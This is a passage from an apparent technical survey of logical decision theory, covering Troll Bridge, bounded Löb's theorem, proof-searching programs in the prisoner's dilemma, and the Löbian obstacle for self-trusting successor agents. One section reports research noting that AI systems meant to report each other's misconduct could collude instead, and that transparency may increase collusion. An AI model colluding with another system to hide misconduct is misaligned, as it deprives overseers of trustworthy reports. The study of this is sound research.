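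Demski also compared the agent to a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move must therefore be a mistake. When the same reader pressed him, Demski conceded that a move that looks bad can be a fair reason to expect bad moves later. He still rejected circular reasoning in which the move looks bad only because of the blunders that would follow, and the player expects those blunders only because the move looks bad.

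He thought the proof-based agent might escape this charge, since it never takes a risk and would cross only if something had gone wrong. He was much surer that the charge applies to an agent that uses probabilities. This agent assigns probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. Under its version of the chicken rule, it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and wades if it assigns probability 0 to wading. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, wading in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

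Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing brings −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Crossing had an expected utility of −10 and wading had 0, so the agent can only have crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll then blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The agent becomes certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, so it wades. It would do the same if the explosion brought only −0.000001, even though a safe crossing brings 10.

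Here the plain-English defence is much weaker, because this agent could have crossed as a calculated risk. It would cross only by the chicken rule, but only because it has already accepted the proof. According to Demski, an agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. Occasional random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings.

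Some defenders of proof-based decision theory reply that the problem is unfair, because in this case it makes perfect sense for the agent to think it controls PA's consistency. Demski accepts that his objection to the proof-based agent depends almost entirely on this point. The probabilistic version doesn't depend on it in the same way, because the troll in that version reacts only to how the agent came to cross.

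### Obeying a proof or defying it

The chicken rule protects an agent from spurious proofs, but in Troll Bridge the same rule misleads it. Stephen Casper turned this conflict into a dilemma. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) defines an "Achilles heel" as a weakness in decision-making that leads a capable system to choose badly in a few special situations but does little harm elsewhere. In a later explanation for newcomers, Casper asked what a robot should do if it proves that it will take a certain action.

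If the robot always obeys such proofs, then by Löb's theorem there is a proof that it will take the five-dollar bill, and anyone who shows it this proof can make it do so. A robot that is willing to disobey its proofs avoids this problem, but the troll can exploit that willingness.

Löb's theorem needs □P → P only for one particular P, and the robot's program supplies that instance. Some readers thought the robot would also have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do, but the argument doesn't require this. A better objection is that a proof presented to the robot has to be about how the robot responds to that same proof. Slepnev built the program Q to solve this problem, but Casper's informal sketch leaves the step out. The dilemma also applies only to agents that act on proofs of this kind. An agent that always crosses bridges and always takes the ten avoids both traps, though it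 will do badly on other problems.

Another reader asked whether the robot could obey its proofs with only 99.9 per cent probability. This can block both arguments, but Casper, following Demski, found it unprincipled. There are good reasons to bring an agent's beliefs closer to what it can prove, but here doing so would make its decisions worse.

Casper's remedy is to separate what the robot expects if it crosses from what it can deduce by assuming that it crosses. Even if the assumption leads to a contradiction, the robot keeps its earlier estimate of the bridge's safety. Implementing this would require specifying where the estimate comes from and which deductions may change it.

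Demski suggested in the discussion of his post that an agent could learn such estimates from experience. The estimates would have to match what happens whenever the agent takes the action, but they could contradict its proofs about actions it doesn't take. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges could then keep crossing. A critic worried that such an agent would ignore a proof that its expectation is wrong, and Demski replied that any solution to Troll Bridge has to give up something of this sort.

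The critic preferred an agent that stops thinking when it notices that a line of thought will do harm. Demski answered that such an agent would need a reliable rule for when to stop. The harmful proof is short, while an agent's other beliefs need time to become reasonable, so an agent that stops early enough to miss the proof may act on very poor estimates.

### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

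A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" clause couldn't be true. When an agent is a deterministic program that returns 2, any conditional that begins "if this program returned 1" is a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue that decision theory needs such conditionals, and that some of them make good sense. We can imagine how the encryption that protects the Internet would fail if P equalled NP (that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve). It seems we could still sensibly imagine this after someone had proved that P doesn't equal NP. But in ordinary logic all counterpossibles are vacuously true, so none is more valid than any other.

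Another approach, besides searching for proofs, is to draw a graph in which the agent's algorithm has its own node. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, arrows lead from this node to both players' moves. To evaluate an action, one changes the node's value and follows the arrows, much as in Pearl's causal models.

An agent could use this method if it could build the graph, but Soares and Fallenstein knew of no way to do that. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in the world, even when it was written in another programming language. It would also have to handle partial copies, such as an opponent who makes the same move 80 per cent of the time and the opposite move otherwise. It would need a rule for how changing one logical fact affects others, including the behaviour of programs that only roughly predict the agent. If an algorithm returns something it can't return, some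 law of logic has to fail, and Soares and Fallenstein doubted whether it makes sense to ask which one.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questioned the need for impossible suppositions. He had refereed a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. An agent following the theory asks what would happen if the theory, treated as a mathematical function, gave a certain output for the present problem. Schwarz saw three difficulties with this.

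Mathematicians make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but then they accept whatever follows. Treated this way, the supposition that the theory recommends taking both boxes would imply that the second box is empty, that it holds a million, and that it contains a round square. Schwarz's second worry was that an agent's probabilities become incoherent if it stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes. Lastly, the supposition concerns a general function rather than an event at a particular time and place. Supposing a different output for this problem might also change the function's outputs for other problems, in which case the theory could recommend an act because of its advantages in a quite different situation.

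Schwarz also distinguished the supposition from an ordinary English conditional. If the second box is empty, it is natural to say that you would get nothing by taking only that box, however well people who take one box do in the long run. He therefore recommended that defenders of the theory talk only about what would hold if the theory gave a different output, not about what would happen if the agent acted differently. This clarifies what the theory claims, but not how an agent should calculate with the supposition.

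### Suppositions that could be true

Schwarz proposed the alternative supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This could be true, since there are possible agents who choose A. It suits a person, who doesn't know exactly how their mind works. But a formal agent has its complete source code as data, and arithmetic settles what that program returns. To use Schwarz's supposition, the agent would have to set aside part of what it knows about itself, and it would need a rule for deciding which part.

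The post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* argues that no account of logically impossible worlds could be fully satisfactory, because anyone who reasons about such worlds for long enough reaches a contradiction. It offers two replacements.

The first is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if a deterministic agent had acted differently. While deciding, the agent is uncertain what it will do, and it reasons with ordinary conditionals. A formal agent therefore needs some way to stay uncertain until it acts. In replies under *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, its author accepted that this probably requires playing chicken, which makes Troll Bridge a problem for nonrealism too.

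The second is policy-dependent source code. To consider a different action, the agent imagines that it has a different program that returns that action, so the imagined world contains no contradiction. In Troll Bridge, the agent would imagine a program that crosses. PA's consistency doesn't depend on which program is running, so the agent would have no reason to think that crossing makes an explosion certain. PA by itself would prove only that crossing brings 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't. To choose, the agent would still need either an axiom that PA is consistent or a probability that it is.

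The agent would also need a rule for picking the imagined program, since infinitely many programs cross the bridge and a troll that cares why the agent crosses may treat them differently. One possible rule is to change the original program as little as possible, adding only an instruction to cross in this one situation. The same approach works in Newcomb's problem if the predictor reads the agent's source code, because the predictor would read the altered program and predict accordingly. But if the predictor runs the separately written agent2(), altering the agent's code doesn't change the prediction, and the agent takes both boxes. To avoid this, the agent has to imagine a change in agent2() as well, so it must first work out that the two programs are related.

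## Finite proof searches and agents that read each other's code

Most of the agents so far consult an oracle about proofs of any length. A program that has to stop can only search up to some limit, and this changes which facts about the search are provable. PA can't prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA, but if a sentence has no proof of up to a million symbols, PA can prove that by checking every candidate. Limits also let agents differ in strength, which matters when other provers in the world are searching for proofs about the agent.

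### Löb's theorem with a limit

The notation □ₙS means that S has a proof of at most n symbols. A version of Löb's theorem for one fixed limit would be false. For example, PA can prove, by a check of every text of up to 1,000 symbols, that none of them is a proof of 0=1. It therefore proves "if 0=1 has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols, then 0=1", but it doesn't prove 0=1.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gets around this with a family of sentences p(k), one for each number k. In its simplest form, the theorem is:

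- If PA proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a threshold beyond which PA proves p(k) for all k.

The parameter k is the search limit, and it usually also appears in the code of the programs that p(k) describes. The assumption needs a single proof that covers every k. Checking all the candidate proofs of 0=1 doesn't provide one, because the check gets longer as k increases.

The theorem assumes that the theory can describe any computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols (as binary notation does), and use abbreviations. It also assumes a bound on how much longer a proof gets when the theory verifies it from the inside. Critch allows this bound to grow quickly, as long as its value for proofs of about log k symbols stays well below the search limit. He expects that in real theorem provers the bound would be roughly proportional to the length of the original proof.

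With a proportional bound, the proof starts by setting m to the square root of k, which for large k is much bigger than log k and much smaller than k.

1. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula B(k) for which PA proves B(k) ↔ (□ₘB(k) → p(k)), for all k.
2. Suppose B(k) has a proof of at most m symbols. Verifying that proof inside PA takes some fixed multiple of m symbols. Together with line 1, this gives a proof of p(k), and for large k the total is below k. So □ₘB(k) → □ₖp(k).
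3. By assumption □ₖp(k) → p(k), so □ₘB(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to B(k). PA has now proved B(k) for all large k, in one proof of fixed length.
4. To apply this proof to a particular k, one adds a few lines that mention k, which takes about log k symbols. For large k the result is shorter than m. So □ₘB(k) holds, and p(k) follows from line 3.

In the proof without limits, □B always follows once B is proved. Here the same step is line 4, and it works only because the length of the proof of B(k) grows much more slowly than the limit.

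### Two programs that wait for each other

In Critch's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get more by submitting a different program.

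Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004, with a program that cooperates exactly when the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and if one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's program defects too. But if someone adds a comment to one of the copies, both defect.

FairBot, a more robust agent, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, though it might seem that both searches would run out because each program's choice depends on the other's. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them answered incorrectly at first.

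Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates. PA proves this implication for all k from the source code, so by the bounded theorem p(k) is true for all large k, and the two programs cooperate.

The two programs needn't be copies of each other. Let A say that the first program cooperates and B that the second does. Ignoring the limits on proof length, the source code gives □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B), and Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation. In Critch's version with limits, the two programs may have different limits, and each search gets some extra length that depends on the size of the opponent's code. Any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the opponent cooperates will cooperate with each other once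 both limits pass some threshold.

Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable because PA is sound, so an opponent that provably cooperates does cooperate. They also observe that two FairBots can cooperate while relying on theories that contradict each other, such as PA+□⊥ and PA+¬□⊥. But the FairBot that uses PA+□⊥ is exploitable. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent will defect, but PA+□⊥ proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates with it.

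### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to do better. It cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+¬□⊥ proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

Both agents are formulas that refer to proofs of any length. With Critch's payoffs, the program in each row earns the following against the program in each column:

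| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The condition about DefectBot needs the stronger theory. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA+¬□⊥ does. The same reasoning shows that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. So when PrudentBot plays its copy, the only remaining condition is that PA proves the copy cooperates. This follows from Löb's theorem, so both cooperate. If both searches used PA, PrudentBot would defect against its copy.

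An agent of this kind can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot by checking only how each plays against it. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. CooperateBot provably cooperates too, so the agent has to treat the two opponents alike. PrudentBot can distinguish them because it also checks how each would play against DefectBot.

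Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against CooperateBot, which some readers may find unfair, with the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus "could" have mutated into something worse and didn't, so the payoffs can be written as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

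An unexploitable agent can still be suboptimal. DefectBot is unexploitable, but it earns 1 against FairBot, while PrudentBot earns 2. PrudentBot does badly against TrollBot, which cooperates only with agents that PA proves would cooperate with DefectBot. For any two modal agents that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

### When the default action decides

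In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell renamed FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compared it with its mirror image CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs with a large limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous and never exploits anyone. A short proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. Critch, Dennis and Russell suggest that institutions could behave the same way. Two organisations that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other might start to defect once they can inspect each other's rules. This is an analogy, as the theorem covers only programs that search for proofs.

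These results extend to programs that act partly at random. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. With a large enough search limit, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q−1, or q² if their random choices are independent. For q=0.9, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

Other programs in the paper search for proofs of conditionals, which brings them closer to agents that act on consequence statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and it cooperates with its copy and with DUPOC. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would make its conditional vacuously true, so CIMCIC would cooperate. Therefore no such proof exists, just as under the chicken rule.

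DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". A proof that DIMCID defects also makes this conditional vacuously true, but DIMCID responds by defecting, which makes the proof correct. By the bounded theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against everyone once its limit is large enough. This is the same spurious proof as in the five-and-ten problem, and people who knew Löb's theorem very well missed it. The 2022 paper set the match between DIMCID and CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) corrected the error.

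The 2022 paper lists ten open problems, and its successor makes progress on four of them:

| Problem from 2022 | Result of Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|
| DUPOC against CUPOD | DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates |
| DUPOC against DIMCID | Both defect |
| CUPOD against CIMCIC | Depends on an unsolved question about proof length |
| A PrudentBot with a search limit | Exists, but its match against its copy depends on the same question |

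One of the others is the conjecture about a self-referring proof of Löb's theorem. Two more are to develop a provability logic that tracks proof lengths and to write software that uses it to calculate the limit each match requires. Another is to determine when a population that includes DUPOCs will come to reward cooperation that others can verify. Another concerns a game with a third, more harmful action, where an agent should aim for mutual cooperation and fall back on mutual defection.

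The last question is whether two DUPOCs can run on an ordinary computer and cooperate. Searching through texts in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a programmer who already has the proof can put it first, and both programs then finish almost at once. The interesting question is how much the two programs can differ before this stops working.

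### The 2026 proofs

Critch, Dennis and Russell had assumed that verifying a proof inside the formal system multiplies its length by at most a constant. Duclaux and colleagues instead fixed a particular extension of PA and proved a weaker bound for it, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the bounded theorem, because the proofs in question have only about log k symbols, and any fixed power of log k is smaller than k once k is large enough. Ignoring constants, the sixteenth power of log₂ k is smaller than k only from about k = 3×10³² upwards. The theorems prove that such thresholds exist but don't calculate them.

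The authors checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of them for the bound on verifying proofs. AI systems wrote most of the code. Lean's kernel checks every step, so readers don't have to trust those systems, but they still have to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

DUPOC defects against CUPOD, and CUPOD cooperates. This holds for every limit, but only in a proof system where the two actions are interchangeable. Each program is the other with the actions swapped, but that alone doesn't show that they take opposite actions because, as the 2022 paper noted, swapping the actions in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave their theory two constants for the actions, with an axiom that one is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which.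 Swapping the constants throughout a proof then yields another proof of the same length, so the two searches succeed or fail together and the programs take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

### Proving that a search found nothing

Finding a proof and showing that none exists can take very different amounts of work. Consider a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Because the proof system is sound, the program finds no such proof and defects, even though no proof of at most k symbols shows that it will. So a proof that a search fails can be longer than the search's limit.

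This matters when one program's cooperation depends on another program's failed search. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is literally CUPOD. Its search fails against DUPOC, so it cooperates. But DUPOC will cooperate in return only if it can prove, within the same limit, that CupodTrollBot's search failed, and nobody knows whether it can.

The obstacle is a finite version of Gödel's second theorem. For each n, a consistent theory such as PA can prove that none of its proofs with n or fewer symbols reaches a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least some fixed small power of n symbols. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it is still unknown whether about n symbols are enough. If DUPOC could prove within its limit that CupodTrollBot cooperates, about n symbols would be enough. Nine of the paper's 78 pairings among twelve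 programs depend on this question.

PrudentBot has the same problem. To check that its copy defects against DefectBot, it has to prove that one of the copy's proof searches failed. The original PrudentBot used a stronger theory to prove this, but when searches are limited, the only substitute is a longer search. If both of PrudentBot's searches have the same limit and a proof of the failure doesn't fit within it, PrudentBot defects against its copy and against DUPOC. A much higher limit for the DefectBot check alone should help, because a complete record of the failed search would then fit.

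The same question affects cooperation based on Payor's lemma. In Critch's 2023 version, each member of a group cooperates if it proves □E → E, where E is the statement that the whole group cooperates. Limits are easy to add by having each member search for a proof of □ₕE → E with at most k symbols, where h is slightly smaller than k.

1. A proof of E with at most h symbols becomes a proof of □ₕE → E with a few extra lines. If h leaves enough room for them, every member finds the longer proof and cooperates.
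2. So □ₕE → E holds for all large k, and PA shows this in one proof of fixed length.
3. For large k, that proof, applied to the particular k, fits within the limit. Every member finds it and cooperates.

Like the lemma, this argument needs neither the auxiliary sentence nor a bound on verifying proofs inside PA. But the members act on weaker evidence than FairBot does, which can change the outcome when proof lengths are limited. Suppose one member always defects. Then E is false, and □ₕE → E is equivalent to the claim that E has no proof of at most h symbols. Without limits, PA can't prove that E is unprovable, so the others defect too. With limits, PA can prove that E has no proof of at most h symbols, and if that proof fits within k symbols, the others cooperate with the defector. Whether it fits is the same open question. FairBot avoids this risk because it requires a proof that its opponent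 cooperates.

### An agent stronger than its predictor

An agent whose proof-length limit is far larger than that of another search can prove that the other search failed, and in Newcomb's problem it loses money because of this ability. In Agent Simulates Predictor, discussed earlier with Nesov's diagonal method, the predictor puts the million in the box if it finds a proof of at most n symbols that the agent will take only that box. The agent is Slepnev's from 2010, with a limit that allows proofs long enough to contain a complete record of the predictor's search.

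Suppose the predictor finds a proof that the agent will take only one box. The agent can then prove that the box is full and that taking both boxes brings 1,001,000, so it takes both. The predictor would have proved something false, which is impossible, so it finds no proof and leaves the box empty. The agent also proves this, takes both boxes, and gets 1,000.

A program that just returns "one box" gets the million. Slepnev's agent can get it too if the predictor, instead of the agent, has the far larger limit. The predictor can then follow the agent's whole run, and the agent may be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will predict this. The limited predictor problem is to find an agent design that doesn't do worse because it is stronger than its predictor.

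This is not a fair problem in Fallenstein's sense, because the predictor rewards an agent only if its choice has a short proof. An agent that reached the same choice through a long, complicated calculation would find the box empty. The problem is still a reasonable test, because any real predictor has limits and this one isn't built to defeat a particular theory. Nobody considers it a trick that DUPOC also rewards only cooperation it can verify.

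Nesov's answer was to have the agent decide before it can simulate the predictor, which requires a suitable cut-off. Critch's theorem about fair programs suggests another answer. The agent takes one box if it proves that the box is full, and otherwise takes both. The predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent takes one box. Both programs are FairBots if taking one box and filling the box count as cooperation. So if both proof limits are past the threshold and large enough to allow for the length of the other's code, the box is full and the agent takes only that box. Extra proof power does no harm, because the agent treats a proof that the box is full as a reason not to take the other one.

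But this agent isn't a general solution. If someone fills the box regardless of what the agent does, it still takes one box and gives up 1,000 with no benefit, much as FairBot gives up a higher payoff by cooperating with CooperateBot. The programmer also has to tell it which part of the world is the predictor, whereas Slepnev's agent was supposed to work that out by proof.

### Partial knowledge of the other program

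Real agents seldom have each other's complete source code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the opponent might be. They proved that this information doesn't help if each player can always replace its program with another that takes any action the player likes and that the opponent can't distinguish from the original. In that case, the equilibria in which neither player randomizes have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

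Their interest in this comes from AI safety, where cooperation isn't always welcome. If two AI systems are supposed to report each other's misconduct and each is tempted to do so, mutual cooperation means that they collude and neither reports the other.

They used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting and −1 for being exploited. They took the outcome of each match from their theorems instead of running the proof searches. For the case where programs had full access to each other's source code, they drew 1,000 starting populations at random and let programs that earned more become more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and a version of tit-for-tat.

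They then varied how much information a program had about its opponent, from 0 (none) to 1 (its exact identity). Each program assigned more probability to opponents similar to the real one, with similarity measured by either behaviour or source code. It cooperated if it assigned enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with under full information. For similarity measured by behaviour, the table shows the lowest level of information, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

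| Probability required before cooperating | Information needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these levels, and none did below them. With similarity of source code, a level of 0.07 was enough for the least cautious programs in the table to reach full cooperation.

Two matches in this set, DUPOC's against programs called DBot and EBot, depend on the open question about proof length, and these figures assume that proofs of failure don't fit within the limit. On the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations with full access reached full cooperation. With partial information, full cooperation still appeared at high levels of information, but no longer at every level above a single threshold. The paper predicts that more transparency will also produce more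 collusion among large language models, but none of the eight programs is a language model, and each follows a fixed rule that its designers chose.

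## Trusting one's own later proofs: the Löbian obstacle

The agents described so far make only one choice. Most real choices lead to further ones, so their results depend on what the agent, or a program it builds, later does because it has found a proof. To predict those results, the agent has to reason about proofs that nobody has found yet. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) showed that this reasoning fails even when an agent considers handing its task to a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

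### One agent, one successor, one goal

Suppose agent A has a goal G and takes an action only if PA proves that the action achieves G. A can hand its task to a successor B, which follows the same rule. From then on, G depends only on B. Action 1 achieves G and action 2 ruins it, and PA proves both from the world's program. B first checks whether PA proves B=2 → G, and takes action 2 if it does. Otherwise, B takes action 1 if PA proves B=1 → G.

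If PA proved B=2 → G, B would take action 2 and G would fail, so PA would have proved a falsehood. B therefore moves on to action 1, which achieves G.

But A can't prove this. B=2 is equivalent to □⊥, as with the modal UDT agent that checked the five-dollar bill before the ten, so PA would have to prove its own consistency to prove that B won't take action 2. A therefore doesn't hand over the task.

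In such a tiny case, A could simply trace B's program if B considered action 1 first. But the usual reason to build a successor is that it will find proofs that A hasn't found. A then needs a general argument, which is that B will have a proof that its action achieves G, so the action will achieve G. For each action b, this requires

□(B=b → G) → (B=b → G)

By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it already proves B=b → G. A therefore can't rely on B's proofs in general, a limitation called the **Löbian obstacle**. The same problem arises if B is A tomorrow, so an agent of this kind can't use the argument even to approve leaving its own program unchanged.

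### Successors with weaker theories

If A uses PA+¬□⊥ and B still uses PA, then A can prove B≠2 and hand over the task. To allow more successors, let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves S, then S" as an axiom. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, which can trust one that uses T₃. The chain ends with an agent that uses PA and can't trust any successor in this way. The starting theory limits the number of handovers, and each generation can prove less than the one before it.

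An infinite descending list of theories would remove the limit, but no such list works if PA can verify that each theory contains PA and proves the next one consistent. Let X be the statement that every theory on the list is inconsistent.

1. In PA+¬X, some theory on the list is consistent. It proves that the next theory is consistent, so it proves ¬X.
2. That consistent theory therefore includes everything PA+¬X proves, so PA+¬X is consistent too.
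3. PA+¬X has now proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and PA proves X.
4. The first theory on the list contains PA, so it proves that the second is inconsistent. It also proves that the second is consistent, so it is itself inconsistent.

Another option is to let the length of proofs shrink instead of the strength of the theory. For any particular n and S, PA proves □ₙS → S by checking every candidate proof, as in the last section's example of 0=1. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when a single statement covers proofs of every length. So an agent can trust a successor limited to proofs of n symbols if its own limit is high enough to carry out this argument. Each generation then has a lower limit than the one before.

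### The same theory for every generation

In 2017 Slepnev restated the problem in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone asks a program X either whether it wants some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X can read Y's source code. X should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but no chain of successors may lead to a program that refuses chocolate. A tiling agent, according to LessWrong's reference page on the term, repeatedly creates similar or slightly better versions of itself.

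A program is good if no chain of accepted successors starting with it leads to a program that refuses the chocolate. The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y exactly when PA proves that Y is good. This program is good because PA is sound, but it rejects copies of itself because PA cannot prove that it is good. If PA could, it would also prove "if PA proves that Y is good, then Y is good" for every Y, including one that refuses the chocolate. PA would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

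Benja Fallenstein found a way for every generation to use the same theory, called **parametric polymorphism** after a programmers' term for code that works for every value of a type parameter. The theory, T, is PA with a new constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and an axiom for every formula φ:

- If κ>0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1).

T is consistent because its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true. Suppose they are true when κ is n. Then every theorem φ(κ) of T is true when κ is n, so the new axioms are also true when κ is n+1.

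The program now accepts Y exactly when T proves that no chain from Y reaches a refusal within κ handovers. T can prove that the program has this property. The program takes the chocolate, which settles the case κ=0. If κ>0, any successor it accepts has a proof covering κ handovers, and the axiom then guarantees the property for κ−1 handovers. Adding the handover to that successor gives κ. So the program accepts itself, and since the theorem holds for every κ, no chain of any length reaches a refusal.

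However, T can never prove κ>0. If it did, the axioms for statements that don't mention κ would reduce to □S → S, and by Löb's theorem T would prove everything. The agent therefore always has to allow for the possibility that κ is 0 and it can no longer trust later proofs. It also can't prove that its successors will take chocolate forever, only that they will do so for κ handovers.

### Comparing a successor with oneself

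Slepnev's post also discusses a condition that avoids the obstacle within plain PA, namely that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. Suppose X takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves this condition. X accepts itself, because no program can lose in fewer steps than itself. X is also safe, because if some chain from X reached a refusal, the second program in the shortest such chain would be one step closer to the refusal than X. But X accepted that program only because PA proved this impossible.

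Wei Dai suggested a program X that accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y takes chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept too. X trivially accepts itself. Every later program in the chain is one that X would have accepted, so each takes the chocolate. But X has to reject any successor more permissive than itself, including one that uses a stronger theory and can therefore recognise more safe programs.

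### Proving that there will be a proof

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, changed the definition of a good program instead. A program X is *provably careful* (the name isn't Payor's) if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor Y it accepts, PA proves that Y is provably careful. The definition refers to itself only inside a statement about what PA proves, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees that it is well defined.

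Suppose the program accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is provably careful. The program is itself provably careful, because it takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only when the required proof exists. PA proves this in a line or two, so the program accepts itself.

The program only has to prove that there will be a proof whenever a successor comes along. It doesn't have to prove in advance that all its successors' proofs will be right. Concluding that the chocolate gets taken requires assuming that PA is sound. Under that assumption, each accepted program really is provably careful, so it takes the chocolate, and the same applies to the next one. The program can't make this argument within PA, so its designer has to make it.

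According to Payor, the new program accepts everything the older one accepted, and it also accepts the older program as a successor. It doesn't accept a program that looks for a proof that a proof exists. The case of a successor that refuses chocolate shows why. PA refutes the claim that this successor is provably careful, so for the program to be accepted, PA would have to prove □□⊥ → □⊥, and the table in the Background section shows that it doesn't.

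One reader objected that the definition might have infinitely many solutions, so that programs using different ones wouldn't trust each other, but withdrew the objection because all the solutions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem. Payor credited the idea to a comment from 13 years earlier and called the result brittle. It works because the extra box comes just before another proof search of the same kind.

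The method also fails for a goal that a chain must eventually reach, unlike the chocolate goal, which a chain must never violate. Suppose some program in the chain has to press a button. By analogy, call X careful if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that PA proves careful. Let P hand over to a copy of itself if PA proves P careful, and otherwise press the button. If the proof exists, P hands over to a provably careful successor, and if it doesn't, P presses the button. P is careful either way, and PA can prove it. So P hands over, each copy does the same, and no program ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this kind of failure the procrastination paradox.

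### Giving up introspection

All these designs leave Löb's theorem in place. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looked for logics of knowledge and belief in which one can't derive it. A standard logic of belief includes positive introspection, Bφ → BBφ, where Bφ means "the agent believes φ". This corresponds to the third derivability condition. The logic also includes an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. If the agent can consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for its beliefs, and the logic is inconsistent, just as PA would be if it proved its own consistency.

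Ahrenbach's main system makes these changes:

- **Kept:** the agent believes and knows the consequences of what it believes and knows (the second derivability condition, for both B and K); what it knows is true (Kφ → φ); it believes what it knows (Kφ → Bφ); its beliefs are consistent (Bφ → ¬B¬φ); and it knows every theorem of the logic.
- **Dropped:** positive introspection, and negative introspection (if the agent doesn't know or believe something, it knows or believes that it doesn't), for both knowledge and belief.
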